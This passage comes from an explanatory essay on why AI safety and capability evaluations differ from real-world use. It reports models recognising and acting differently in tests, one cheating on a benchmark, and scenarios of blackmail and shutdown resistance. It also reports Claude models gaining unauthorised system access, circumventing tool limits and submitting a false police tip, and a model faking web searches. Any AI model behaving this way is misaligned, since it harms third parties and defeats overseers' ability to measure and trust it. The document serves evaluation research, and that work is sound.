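The main result doesn't depend on Opus. When Gringras left it out, map-reduce still lowered the average score of the other five models by 5.6 points. The figures for Opus itself, including the contrast with Llama, will remain less certain until somebody repeats the study with software built using a different model. Gringras recommends this and has published the code. An earlier Claude model wrote the sycophancy questions, which may also have biased the results.

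The study covers bias, sycophancy, truthfulness and refusals. Gringras didn't test more serious dangers, such as help with weapons or deliberate deception, so the same percentages may not apply to them.

### How a staged input can give the test away

Answer options can change a score even if the model treats every question as real. A different problem, which researchers call *evaluation awareness*, arises if the model can tell that it is being tested. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) traces the first report of this to 2024, when Claude 3 Opus said during a search task that something in its input might be there "as a joke or to test if I was paying attention".

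Many ways of preparing inputs could leave clues that they are part of a test. A request that contains every detail a grader will check doesn't look like something a busy developer typed, and a simulated customer may be suspiciously polite and well organised. An invented company whose few emails are all about the same secret looks even more like a test.

To measure recognition, Li and colleagues show a model a transcript of a conversation and ask whether it came from a test or from real use. They compiled 20 versions of the question, four from an earlier study, and for each model they used up to five that worked best on a sample. Some versions ask directly. Others ask about clues, such as whether a slightly wrong answer would harm anyone, whether the person asking already seems to know what a good answer looks like, or whether the conversation has the informal tone and spontaneous phrasing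 of a real one. A conversation's score is the share of questions the model answered with "test".

The researchers then calculated the AUROC, which is the chance that a randomly chosen test gets a higher score than a randomly chosen real conversation, counting ties as half. A model that guesses gets 0.5 and a perfect one gets 1. A question that mentions testing may make a model answer "test" more often, which can distort simple accuracy. The AUROC doesn't change if this happens equally for both kinds of conversation, because their order stays the same.

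The 12 models scored between 0.76 and 0.89 at distinguishing 413 tests from 333 real conversations, so they can usually tell tests from real use when asked, though they make many mistakes. Claude Opus 4.6 scored highest, and the newest model from each of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google did better than that company's older ones.

The question about spontaneous phrasing was among the most useful for four of the six models in one comparison, which suggests that tidy inputs help models recognise tests. But Li and colleagues didn't vary tidiness by itself, and a model could also recognise a public benchmark because it saw the questions in training. The style of the replies mattered too, as every model judged real conversations with replies by Claude models to be more like real use than those with replies by GPT or Gemini models.

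A model may recognize a test even when the task is realistic. Li and colleagues asked GPT-5.4 about conversations from GDPval, a benchmark of professional work. Asked about the motive behind them, the model nearly always said that somebody wanted a practical task done, but it usually identified the same conversations as a test when asked where they came from. Building tests from real traffic could remove some of the clues that a conversation is a test.

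In *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025), Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute object to the conclusion that models "know" when they are in a test. They point out that a program that can sort photographs into indoor and outdoor scenes doesn't know whether its own computer is indoors. Likewise, a model that can tell whether somebody else's conversation is a test may never consider whether its own is. Li and colleagues partly accept this point and treat their scores as an upper limit on what a model would notice unprompted, provided that it answers their questions honestly.

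Researchers can also look for test awareness without asking the model, by reading the reasoning it writes before answering and counting how often it mentions being in a test. According to Li and colleagues, Apollo Research found such remarks in up to a third of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's runs in tests for scheming, which means covertly pursuing goals that people didn't intend. *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025) adds that the model often worked out the purpose of the test as well. These counts are probably too low, because a model can recognise a test without mentioning it.

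Researchers can also look inside a model for signs that it recognizes a test. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) trained a simple classifier on the internal activity of six models as they read prompts. The classifier separated test prompts from real ones with an AUROC above 0.7 in every model. This shows that the internal activity contains information about whether a prompt is a test, but not that the models use it.

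### When recognition changes behaviour

Recognition distorts a safety score only if the model also behaves differently when it thinks it is in a test. Let *a* be the share of test inputs that a model takes for tests, and *b* the share of real inputs that it mistakes for tests. Let *S* be its rate of safe behaviour when it believes it is in a test and *U* the rate when it doesn't. If the inputs are otherwise alike, its score in the test is *aS* + (1 − *a*)*U* and its score in use is *bS* + (1 − *b*)*U*. Subtracting one from the other gives:

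deployment gap = (*a* − *b*) × (*S* − *U*)

Suppose a model correctly identifies 80% of tests, mistakes 10% of real requests for tests, and behaves safely 99% of the time when it classifies an input as a test and 90% of the time otherwise. Its rate of safe behaviour is then (0.8 − 0.1) × (99 − 90) = 6.3 percentage points higher in tests than in real use. If its behaviour doesn't depend on this classification, the gap is zero however well it identifies tests. The gap can also be negative. A model that classifies its situation as a simulation may behave worse because it predicts no real consequences, and the test will then overstate how dangerous it is.

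An AUROC is evidence only about *a* and *b*, but system cards, the reports that developers publish with new models, contain some evidence about behaviour. Li and colleagues report that in the 2025 card for Claude Sonnet 4.5, the share of cases in which the model mentioned being in a test rose from 20% to 80% during training. They also say that the model behaved differently because it recognised the tests. If a model's safety test results improve over the same period, its developer can't easily tell how much of the improvement will carry over to real use.

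Even when a model behaves better in tests it recognises, recognition may not be the cause. The scenarios that look most artificial may also be the ones where the right choice is most obvious. Researchers can separate these explanations by keeping the input the same and strengthening or weakening a pattern in the model's internal activity that is associated with recognising tests. Li and colleagues report that two research teams in 2025, and Anthropic in its system cards for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, found that doing this changed safety-related behaviour.

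This is the strongest evidence that recognition affects behaviour, and it partly answers the objection from Summerfield and colleagues, because it doesn't require asking the model to classify anything. But altering the pattern may also affect other things, such as how seriously the model takes the situation. And an experiment that alters the model doesn't measure *S* − *U* in the unaltered model.

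Recognizing a test can also raise a model's capability scores. Li and colleagues give the example of Claude Opus 4.6, which they say cheated on BrowseComp, a test of web research, by exploiting its knowledge that it was being tested.

### Scenarios that invite bad behaviour

Artificial tests can also make a model look worse than it is. Summerfield and colleagues compare research on scheming with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach language to apes. Some of those researchers unknowingly prompted the animals to make the right signs and then counted the signs as evidence of language. Summerfield and colleagues think many tests of AI models have a similar flaw because they steer the model towards the behaviour they are meant to detect.

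Summerfield and colleagues' main example is a study in which a model played an assistant at a fictional company. The model learned from an email that an employee was having an affair, and in some runs it used this to blackmail him. They point out that the scenario put the model under strong pressure and ruled out other ways of reaching its goal, as acknowledged in the study's supplementary material. The results show that a model can blackmail someone, but they give little idea of how often it would do so in a less contrived situation.

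A frightening story can also make an ordinary result look sinister. A model told both to finish a set of problems at all costs and to shut down sometimes keeps working on the problems, and researchers may describe this as resisting shutdown. Summerfield and colleagues suggest testing the same kind of conflict on a harmless subject, such as telling a model to recommend one dessert while informing it that another is better. If the model wavered just as much, the original result might only show that models handle contradictory instructions inconsistently.

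Such control conditions would make these tests much more informative. The criticism is weaker against studies that only test whether a behaviour is possible. Engineers test a bridge with loads it will rarely carry, and a firm that gives an agent access to all its email might want to know whether the agent could resort to blackmail, even if only in unusual circumstances. But it is a mistake to treat the rate of blackmail in such a scenario as a forecast for ordinary offices. Summerfield and colleagues don't claim that scheming is impossible, or even unlikely in future models.

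A test scenario can also become less useful as it becomes well known. Anthropic has since reported substantial progress in reducing misbehaviour in the original blackmail tests. This may be a real improvement, but people have written so much about the scenario that newer models might recognise it. New scenarios with different details would help show which explanation is right.

Models can also cause harm outside a staged scenario. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during security tests. The evaluators had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected the models to the open internet.

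In one case, Anthropic tested whether Claude Mythos 5 took offensive actions because it believed it was in a simulation. Anthropic edited the record to make clearer that the model was not in one. The model acknowledged a greater possibility of real harm but still took offensive actions, so mistaking reality for a test doesn't seem to have been the main cause in that case. But the test used a single edited record, and the model's instructions still told it to carry out an attack. Anthropic thinks such behaviour is unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody gives Claude that task.

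### A false tip and the end of live web access

Evaluators can make a test more realistic by letting a model use the real internet, but then its mistakes can affect real people. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (9 October 2026) describes four kinds of incident. Claude used a basic software flaw to run commands on someone else's server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, worked around restrictions to reach data that required payment or an access token, and used link-shortening services to get past limits in its tool for fetching web pages. Some of the websites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic says the cases it has found had minimal real-world impact.

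Claude Haiku 4.5 was asked to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. One page was about an unsolved murder in Philadelphia and had a police tip form, which the model filled in and submitted. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) quotes the tip, in which the model claimed to remember somebody "matching the description" near the scene, although the page contained no description of the killer. The model's instructions prohibited logging in, making purchases and submitting anything destructive, but not submitting forms in general. The police system marked the tip as spam, and nobody investigated it. The police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting the tip unacceptable.

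The test combined an artificial request with a real setting. No user wanted to send a tip, so the incident is weak evidence of how often Claude would send false ones for its customers. But a person asked to try out random web pages would probably realise that a murder inquiry was not a suitable place to practise. Claude's failure to avoid it is a weakness that could matter in ordinary use, because customers also give agents incomplete instructions and real pages contain things nobody planned for.

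Anthropic suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it can confirm that its monitoring reliably catches such behaviour. The UK AI Security Institute used to allow internet access as standard in its security tests but no longer does, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). In 9 of 43 runs of one of these tests, Claude Mythos 5 had taken actions beyond the intended scope that affected real people and organisations.

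These decisions are sensible, since the people affected never agreed to take part in a test. But they make the tests less like real use, because many customers will give their agents live access to the web. Evaluators can build copies of websites, but a copy contains only the situations its builder anticipated, and someone copying ordinary websites might never have thought of a murder tip form. A model may also find it easier to recognise a copy as a test.

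As a compromise, evaluators could let models read live pages but block anything they try to submit. They would have to enforce the block outside the model's control, since Claude has already found a way around the limits of a tool meant only to fetch pages.

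## Tests for dangerous capabilities

When evaluators want to know whether a model could help somebody break into a computer network or make a biological weapon, they usually give it as much help as they can. They switch off its safeguards, build it a good scaffold and let it use millions of tokens. In a forecast of ordinary use, these steps would be faults. In a safety test, evaluators have an argument for taking them, which runs roughly like this:

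1. A safety test should set a limit on what a determined user could get out of the model.
2. Determined users will build scaffolds, bring their own expertise and look for ways around the safeguards.
3. Evaluators should therefore do all of this before those users do.

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests leading models, allowed internet access in an earlier security test. It said it wanted to find out what the models could do under the conditions a capable human attacker would have. OpenAI had a similar reason for cleaning up SWE-bench, which it used in its risk framework.

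### Who supplies the help

How much the most determined user matters depends on the decision the test informs. Anyone who downloads a model's weights can remove its safeguards, and the developer can't take the model back. A company that runs the model on its own computers can watch for misuse and block users, although somebody might still steal the weights or write prompts that get past the safeguards.

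OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets a limit of this sort. A model reaches its "Critical" level for cybersecurity if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended real systems without human help, or if it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a hardened target given only a high-level goal. Before Astra's release, OpenAI reported that it could not rule out this level, so it increased testing of its safeguards. A developer can rule out a capability only with a test that gave the model a fair chance to succeed, so this part of the argument seems sound.

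It is less clear whether the people evaluators worry about will have the expertise, since an intelligence agency will but a novice won't. If experts write the questions, the test measures the model together with skills that the novice lacks. Fort gave small models this kind of help by giving them the isolated function.

Risk depends on *uplift*, the increase in a person's chance of success that comes from using the model. Suppose a model solves 90% of laboratory problems when specialists describe them. Specialists solve 70% of the same problems alone and 80% with the model, while novices solve 2% alone and 4% with it. Evaluators could not predict the specialists' gain of 10 points or the novices' gain of 2 from the 90% score. They could therefore ask whether the person they have in mind could supply each kind of help the model receives in the test. That person can usually supply a scaffold,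 since anyone can download one, but often can't supply a precise description of what went wrong in an experiment.

Evaluators may also have only a few days to test a model that other people will use for years, so they can't try every scaffold and setting first. Later scaffolds and settings have multiplied models' scores, as they did for GPT-4 on SWE-bench Lite and GPT-5.6 Sol on ARC-AGI-3. Even if evaluators give a model generous help, users may later get better results, so the test doesn't establish the most the model can do. It also doesn't predict ordinary use, because most users won't give the model that much help.

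Failure is more informative when a test gives the model generous help. If a model fails with a good scaffold, plenty of tokens and no safeguards, it will probably fail for a user who has less. If it succeeds under those conditions, it may or may not have needed the help. When a test gives little help, success is more informative, because the model will probably also succeed for users who have more. Evaluators therefore need a generous test to declare a model safe, and a test with little help to show that ordinary people are already in danger.

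### The cost of underestimating danger

Defenders of generous testing have a further reply: if a test has to be wrong, it should overstate the danger, because underestimating it costs more. This is easy to put in numbers. Let *p* be the probability that a model is dangerous, *L* the loss from releasing a dangerous model, and *R* the loss from restricting a harmless one. Restriction has the lower expected cost when *pL* > (1 − *p*)*R*, which means when

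*p* > *R* / (*L* + *R*)

If a disaster would be 99 times as bad as a needless restriction, the company should restrict the model once the probability of danger passes 1%.

This justifies acting on weak evidence, but not making the evidence look stronger. The formula already accounts for the difference in consequences. If evaluators lean towards danger when they design the test, and managers lean the same way when they read the result, they count the same caution twice, and nobody can tell how much of it there is. It would be better to estimate *p* as honestly as possible and apply the caution when deciding what to do.

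*R* isn't negligible either. Anthropic limited access to Claude Mythos Preview, and OpenAI offers its more permissive version of GPT-6.2 only to approved security users. A small firm outside such programmes can't use these models to look for vulnerabilities in its own systems. The reply is still persuasive when a mistake can't be undone, as with releasing weights, but less so when a company can loosen a restriction a month later.

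### A network with no planted way in

The AI Security Institute's latest security test is useful for judging how generous conditions affect results. It uses *cyber ranges*, which are simulated networks that a model has to break into on its own. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete a range called The Last Ones, a small, weakly defended company network where the designers had planted a route for the attacker. The Institute reports that Mythos completed all 32 steps of the attack in 3 of 10 attempts and averaged 22 steps, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6.

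The Institute then spent five months designing, building and securing a harder range called Zero Energy, which imitates the network of an invented company doing sensitive commercial research. As Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, reports, it worked with the security firm SpecterOps, and the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), Britain's cyber defence agency, reviewed the design. The AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes stronger security controls than in The Last Ones and no route placed there on purpose. Three OpenAI models attempted it:

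| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |

A twelfth run by GPT-6 Astra stopped early because of an unrelated infrastructure fault. The "five hours" in some headlines was the time for GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run, and its typical run took about three times as long.

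This result is much stronger than the one in April because the designers hadn't planted a route. When designers plant a route, they guarantee that the task is solvable and decide how hard it will be, and the model only has to find what they left. On Zero Energy, the models had to find a way in that the designers didn't know about. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) adds that both Astra models formed hypotheses, tested them and built their own tools, which the Institute had not seen in its ranges before. Nobody pointed the models at the right place, whereas evaluators had done so in some of the tests on isolated code.

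Other conditions helped the models, which makes the result weaker evidence about real attacks. For example, the Institute tested both models with their cyber safeguards off. The result therefore applies to somebody who has stolen the model or got past its safeguards, and perhaps partly to the approved users who get fewer refusals. It doesn't show how often a member of the public could get that far, since that depends on how well the safeguards work.

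Zero Energy had automated security controls but no security team monitoring the network and responding. The median run took 15 hours, which would have given such a team a long time to notice something, and an agent that finds its way through a network by trial and error may well attract more attention than one that goes straight to its target. The test can't show whether the models would have avoided detection or kept their access once somebody began looking for them.

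A setup error also gave the models more initial access to internal systems than the Institute had intended. They had no login details, but they started roughly where an attacker would be after gaining a first foothold, so their ability to get in from outside went largely untested. The error doesn't make the result unrealistic, because some real attackers gain a foothold and then look for a way further in. The Institute plans to test the two starting points separately in its next version, which should show how much the error mattered.

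The range was also smaller than most company networks and had no cloud systems or real users. Thesis9 points out that this gave the models fewer ways in but also less network to navigate, so it could have made the task easier or harder overall. The company was invented, so the models had no employees to deceive.

One condition in Zero Energy made the test harder. The models had no internet access, so unlike a human attacker, they couldn't look anything up or download a tool they lacked. The Institute calls its results "a floor, not a ceiling".

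The same caution applies to the failures. GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded, even with the head start, but the Institute accepts that it might have done so with more time, more tokens or different instructions. Sol's results on Zero Energy show that it is much weaker than Astra under the same conditions, but they don't rule out someone succeeding with it.

With twelve successes in twelve runs, we can be 95% confident that the true success rate on this network is at least 78%. But all the runs used one network, so in Brunswik's terms the Institute has sampled only one situation. A company whose defences differ from Zero Energy's can't use the table to estimate its own risk.

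Results on other targets are less uniform. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* describes FrontierCyber, a set of challenges in which a model looks for unknown flaws in real software and hardware. GPT-6 Astra solved 63% of the easy challenges, 30% of the medium ones, 39% of the hard ones and none of the "Elite" ones. GPT-5.6 Sol's success rates on the first three groups were 14%, 15% and 17%. Both models did better on the hard challenges than on the medium ones, so challenges that people find harder are evidently not always harder for models. GPT-6 Astra scored much higher than GPT-5.6 Sol on both tests, but it still often fails on real products.

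The evidence supports OpenAI's Critical rating reasonably well. One of the rating's two criteria is the ability to carry out a new end-to-end attack on a hardened target when given a high-level goal, and the Institute judged that the models could do this. Predicting future break-ins would require knowing more about the attackers.

### Attacks in the field

The NCSC has seen "a marked rise" since September 2026 in cyberattacks that use AI. *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that attackers were using agent software written for authorised security testing, together with cheap open models or illegally resold access to commercial ones. The agency added that none of the weaknesses they exploited were new, and that the agents' tools gave a typical attacker no new capability. AI had made the attacks faster, cheaper and more persistent. *UK Cyber Agency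 Warns of 'Marked Rise' in AI-Driven Attacks* (Faisal, 2026) reports that some attacks caused downtime and others gave attackers a foothold for later activity by agents or people.

These attacks look very different from the runs on Zero Energy. The Astra models did original research on a hardened network, while the attackers mostly tried familiar weaknesses on many organisations in quick succession. GPT-6.2 Astra can't have caused the rise, because OpenAI only launched it in mid-November. The attackers did use scaffolds, as predicted in the argument for generous testing, but they got them ready-made and, as far as the NCSC could see, needed little original research.

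The Last Ones is probably the closer match to the targets of these attacks, because it too is weakly defended. But it tests only whether a model can break into one network, and the damage in real use seems to come from attacking many. A cheap model that succeeds against 1 in 200 organisations would have a 95% chance of failing all ten attempts in a test, and so would look harmless, but an attacker who used it on 10,000 organisations would get into about 50. A test can overstate what a typical attacker does to a strong target and still miss what the same attacker can do to weak ones.

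Records of attacks have their own bias. They contain only what victims notice and report, so they would miss a new kind of attack that nobody detected. Investigators also may not be able to tell which model an attacker used. The records also come late. At the start of November, Martin (2026) wrote in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* that experts had not yet seen a rise in exploitation to match the surge in newly discovered flaws. Three weeks later, the NCSC described a rise in AI-assisted attacks that had begun in September.

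That delay is one of the better arguments for testing models generously before release, because developers who waited for evidence from the field would decide months too late. Tests with safeguards off may also give some warning about open models, which people can run without any safeguards. In the AI Security Institute's internal tests, open models were 6 to 10 months behind the leading models in 2025, and the gap has since narrowed. The Institute warns, however, that this doesn't predict whether open models will match the most recent jumps in capability.

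### ProtocolQA and its answer options

There is no comparable record of biological weapons attacks to check a test against, so developers have relied heavily on written questions. ProtocolQA, one of the best-known sets, uses published laboratory procedures with an error introduced or a step left out. Each question describes a failed result, and the model has to work out what went wrong, originally by choosing from a list of answers.

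Like a patient, someone whose experiment has failed cannot supply the list of answer options. The argument for generous preparation covers only what the person the test is about could provide, so it supports including a scaffold but not answer options.

OpenAI made its own open-answer version of ProtocolQA in 2024. *LABBench2* (Laurent, Bou and colleagues, 2026) has since replaced the whole collection of biology tests that ProtocolQA belonged to. The new ProtocolQA2 has 125 questions with open answers and longer, more complex procedures, some of which the model has to read from a document. On the kinds of task that appear in both collections, accuracy was 26% to 46% lower in the new one, depending on the model and the task. Laurent and colleagues attribute this to open answers and more realistic settings. But they also changed the questions, so the drop isn't a measure of how much the answer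 options had helped.

Another part of LABBench2, on scientific figures, allows a cleaner comparison. Each question comes in three versions: one supplies the figure, one supplies the whole paper, and one requires the model to find the paper. Models did best with the figure and worst when they had to search. In a test of dangerous knowledge, an evaluator who supplies the right page may be doing the part of the task that the model is worst at.

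Open-ended questions need some preparation too. Models tend to suggest several possible errors, so ProtocolQA2 tells them to name only one. That makes grading possible, but a real user would get the whole list and might have to try each suggestion, which could take weeks in a laboratory.

The *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026), a developer's safety assessment, still used the older multiple-choice format for its 82 ProtocolQA questions.

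The report used multiple-choice tests to compare the model with similar open models and found that it did no better. Answer options distort this comparison less, as long as they help every model about equally.

OpenAI also worried that models may know ProtocolQA's published procedures from training. The *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) describes a replacement, TroubleshootingBench, with 156 questions on 52 procedures that aren't available online. Twelve experts with doctorates also answered the questions. OpenAI's o3 did best of the models, but all of them scored below 36.4%, the experts' 80th-percentile score. METR (2026) notes that o3 had outperformed 94% of virologists in their own specialties on another set of troubleshooting questions, the Virology Capabilities Test. How a model compares with experts evidently depends a good deal on which questions the evaluators write.

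### Novices in a laboratory

Active Site, a research organisation, tested directly whether such scores carry over to practical work. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience. Over eight weeks in summer 2025, they attended up to 39 four-hour sessions and worked alone on five tasks that together model the steps of producing a virus. All participants could use the internet, and a randomly chosen half could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, with the safety classifiers off. The researchers had chosen these models partly for their scores on ProtocolQA and the Virology Capabilities Test.

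Of the 77 people with AI, 4 (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with 5 of the 76 without it (6.6%). The AI group did somewhat better at growing cells: 68.8% succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the other group, though the difference just missed statistical significance. The AI group also succeeded at this task about six days sooner. For 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that the researchers tracked, more people reached the step with AI than without it.

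With only nine successes in total, the main comparison can't tell us much. Experts and skilled forecasters had expected 12% of the internet group and 27% of the AI group to finish. At the observed rates, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. Hong and colleagues therefore pooled all the tasks after the fact and estimated that AI makes success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. AI may therefore provide no benefit or a considerable one, but it probably doesn't triple the chance of success.

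Novices gain far more from language models when the work stays on a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), novices with access to several models outscored those with only the internet on seven of eight benchmarks, and outscored experts on three of the four benchmarks with expert scores. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026), which compares such trials, lists 57 participants and a 4.16-fold gain in accuracy for this study. The table compares these results.

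| Test | Who did the work | Models | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test | The model alone | o3 | Better than 94% of virologists |
| Computer-based biology | Novices with AI | Gemini 2.5 Pro, o3, Claude Opus 4 and others | 4.16 times as accurate as novices with the internet |
| Laboratory tasks | Novices with AI | Gemini 2.5, o3, Claude Opus 4 and others | About 1.4 times as likely to succeed (0.74 to 2.62) |

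The models come from the same generation, so their age can't explain why the gain was so much smaller in the laboratory. It was smaller partly because the novices had to work with their hands. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, presumably because a video can show a technique that is hard to put into words.

The novices also had trouble getting the models to perform as well as their benchmark scores suggested they could. Experts write the benchmark questions in technical language and can spot a wrong answer. In the DNA assembly task, the models often gave incorrect sequences and recommended the wrong materials. Novices with AI ordered their materials sooner than those without it, but were no more likely to order the right ones. Even on the computer-based tasks, a model working alone often did better than a novice using it, much as the chatbots in the study by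 Bean and colleagues did better without the patients.

The participants got only four hours of training in using the models, so more practice might have helped. But those who used AI more did no better at growing cells. Their opinion of it also fell during the trial, while people in the internet group became more convinced that AI would have helped them.

The laboratory trial, like the benchmarks, was partly artificial. Active Site supplied an equipped laboratory and the materials, split the work into separate tasks and switched off the classifiers, which made the work easier than it would be for somebody working in secret. But it also barred participants from asking other people for help or studying at home, and it stopped after eight weeks, though a determined person could continue. Hong and colleagues warn against using their result as an estimate of the worst case.

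Novices may not be the worst case. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) suggests that people with some university training in biology could gain more, because they ask more precise questions and can judge the answers. For them, a benchmark written by experts might be a better guide than a trial with novices. Active Site's trial can't settle this, because almost everyone in it was a novice.

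The result is also old for this field. Agents have since taken over more of the digital work, and *ABC-Bench* (2026) found that leading models in a scaffold match or exceed human experts on tasks that combine biology and software. If such agents could also operate automated laboratory equipment, the lack of practical skill that held back the novices would matter less. It is uncertain how much any of this would change the danger. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters thought that a human-caused outbreak would be about twice as likely if a future trial found a fivefold gain from AI.

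Repeating a trial of this size for every new model would be slow, and developers often run less demanding tests. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from the developer Reflection, describes a small trial in which novices had five hours to plan the reconstruction of a dangerous virus on paper, using either Beam or Kimi K3, which was already available. Comparing the two models is a sensible way to test what a new release adds to the existing risk. But the report concludes that neither model materially helps novices, which a small trial with no statistically significant result can't establish. The comparison also can't show what either model adds to an ordinary internet search. Reflection has begun laboratory trials for its more capable models.

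## Measuring and reporting the gap

Active Site needed eight weeks and a laboratory to find out how far benchmark scores carried over to practical work. Evaluators can estimate parts of the deployment gap with much less time and equipment, sometimes using only a benchmark they already have. Methods that need more resources get closer to real use, but measurement after release is possible only once people already depend on the system.

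### Several versions of one task

The easiest method is to write a second version of each task that differs in one feature, and run the same model on both with the same tools and grader. *RealSWE* did this by removing the desired behaviour from bug reports. If nothing else changes, the difference between the two scores is the effect of that feature on those tasks.

Using the same tasks twice also makes the experiment much smaller. Suppose a model solves 60% of tasks with tidy requests and 54% with rough ones. It solves 50% of the tasks both ways, 10% only when the request is tidy and 4% only when it is rough, and it fails the other 36% both ways. An evaluator who wants to measure the 6-point difference to within 4 points either way, with 95% confidence, needs this many tasks:

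n = V × (1.96 / 0.04)²

V is the variance each task contributes. In a paired comparison, it comes only from tasks whose result changes, so V = 0.10 + 0.04 − 0.06² = 0.1364, and n is 328. If the evaluator uses different tasks for the two versions, one set may happen to be harder. V is then 0.60 × 0.40 + 0.54 × 0.46 = 0.4884, and n is 1,173 for each version. Pairing cuts the number of tasks from 2,346 to 328, and the number of runs from 2,346 to 656.

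Some of the changed results will be due to chance, and running the tidy version twice shows how many. Making sure the rough version is realistic is harder, because the evaluator has to imagine how a careless user would write. The method also can't measure the gap on tasks that the benchmark's builders threw out.

### Removing help in steps

Removing one kind of help at a time can understate the effect of removing several, because one kind may substitute for another. For example, a bug report might include an error message that names the faulty file, and the evaluator might add a list of relevant files. Suppose an agent solves 80% of such tasks with both kinds of help, 79% without the list, 78% without the error message, and 50% without either. Removing each one separately lowers the success rate by a total of 3 points, but removing both together lowers it by 30.

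An evaluator can catch this by removing one kind of help after another, without restoring any, and reporting the score at each step. Semgrep took one such step when it replaced the flawed function with the whole file. A buyer can then find the step closest to their own work. In the invented case, a team whose users always paste in error messages should expect about 79%, and a team whose users only describe what went wrong should expect about 50%.

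As with the two parts of the deployment gap, the apparent size of each drop depends on the order in which help is removed, so these scores are better read as measures of performance with the remaining help than as the value of each kind of help. The method also becomes uninformative as scores approach zero. Semgrep's models almost never succeeded when given the whole file, so a further test on the whole codebase could hardly have shown a drop.

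### Replaying ChatGPT conversations

Evaluators can use requests that people have already sent instead of inventing them. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues did this at OpenAI in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, using about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from four releases between August 2025 and March 2026. They removed identifying details, cut each conversation off after a user message, and had a newer model write the next reply. Another model then checked the replies for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such as deceiving the user about tool use. The share of bad replies is a forecast of the share after release, which OpenAI can check by running the same grader on real traffic.

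The forecasts were good at predicting large changes. When the rate of a misbehaviour rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5, they got the direction right in 12 of 13 cases. One of OpenAI's usual tests, a set of prompts that had made earlier models misbehave, got it right in 7 of the 13. For GPT-5.4, however, assuming that every rate would stay the same as for the previous model worked about as well overall as the forecasts, largely because many rates hardly changed.

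The worst forecast was for "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its browser tool as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched the web. Williams and colleagues predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies from GPT-5.4, but the real rate was 35.2. To find out why their forecasts missed, they had GPT-5.4 answer conversations from its own release again. Any difference from its behaviour in real use must come from the test set-up, which is the preparation part of the deployment gap. They isolated the selection part by comparing these results with its replies to the older conversations. The set-up caused most of the largest errors. With a perfect set-up, the worst forecast would have been wrong by a factor of about 2.5 instead of 21. They suspect the main cause was a difference in the software that generated the replies, and have since fixed it.

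Replaying conversations also removes most of the clues that reveal a test. A separate copy of GPT-5.2, judging complete transcripts, classed at least 98.9% of runs from each traditional test as tests, but only 5.1% of the replayed conversations and 5.4% of the real ones. The term *a* − *b* in the formula for the effect of recognition is then close to zero, so recognition can hardly change the score, even if the model would behave very differently in a test it noticed.

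For privacy and technical reasons, the sample excludes people who don't let OpenAI use their data to improve its models, temporary chats, business accounts, conversations with attached files, and requests that reach the model through other companies' software. A law firm that wants an assistant to read its contracts can therefore learn little from these forecasts. The conversations also come from users of an older model, and people may ask a more capable one for different things. The sample is also likely to miss rare failures. A failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations has only about a 10% chance of appearing in a sample of a million.

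Agent sessions are harder to replay because the files and websites the agents acted on have since changed. Running an unreleased model on live systems could also cause the very harm that the test is meant to predict. Williams and colleagues therefore had another model simulate the tools' responses in about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI employees. They gave this simulator the original session, a copy of the code from that time, past tool responses and read-only access to network services. They then had a judge model compare a real session with a simulated one and pick the real one. It picked the simulated one 49.5% of the time, compared with 11.6% when the simulator had none of this material. Guessing would give 50%, but the researchers had tuned the simulator against this judge, and a different judge might be better at telling the sessions apart.

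OpenAI acknowledges that outside evaluators generally can't run such tests because the conversations are private. The best public substitute may be WildChat, a collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024 whose users agreed to publication. Forecasts based on it were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for forecasts based on OpenAI's recent data. When researchers used WildChat to predict which of two models would misbehave less, they were right 63.9% of the time, which is better than guessing but not accurate enough for an outsider to contradict a developer with much confidence.

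### Cursor's own coding requests

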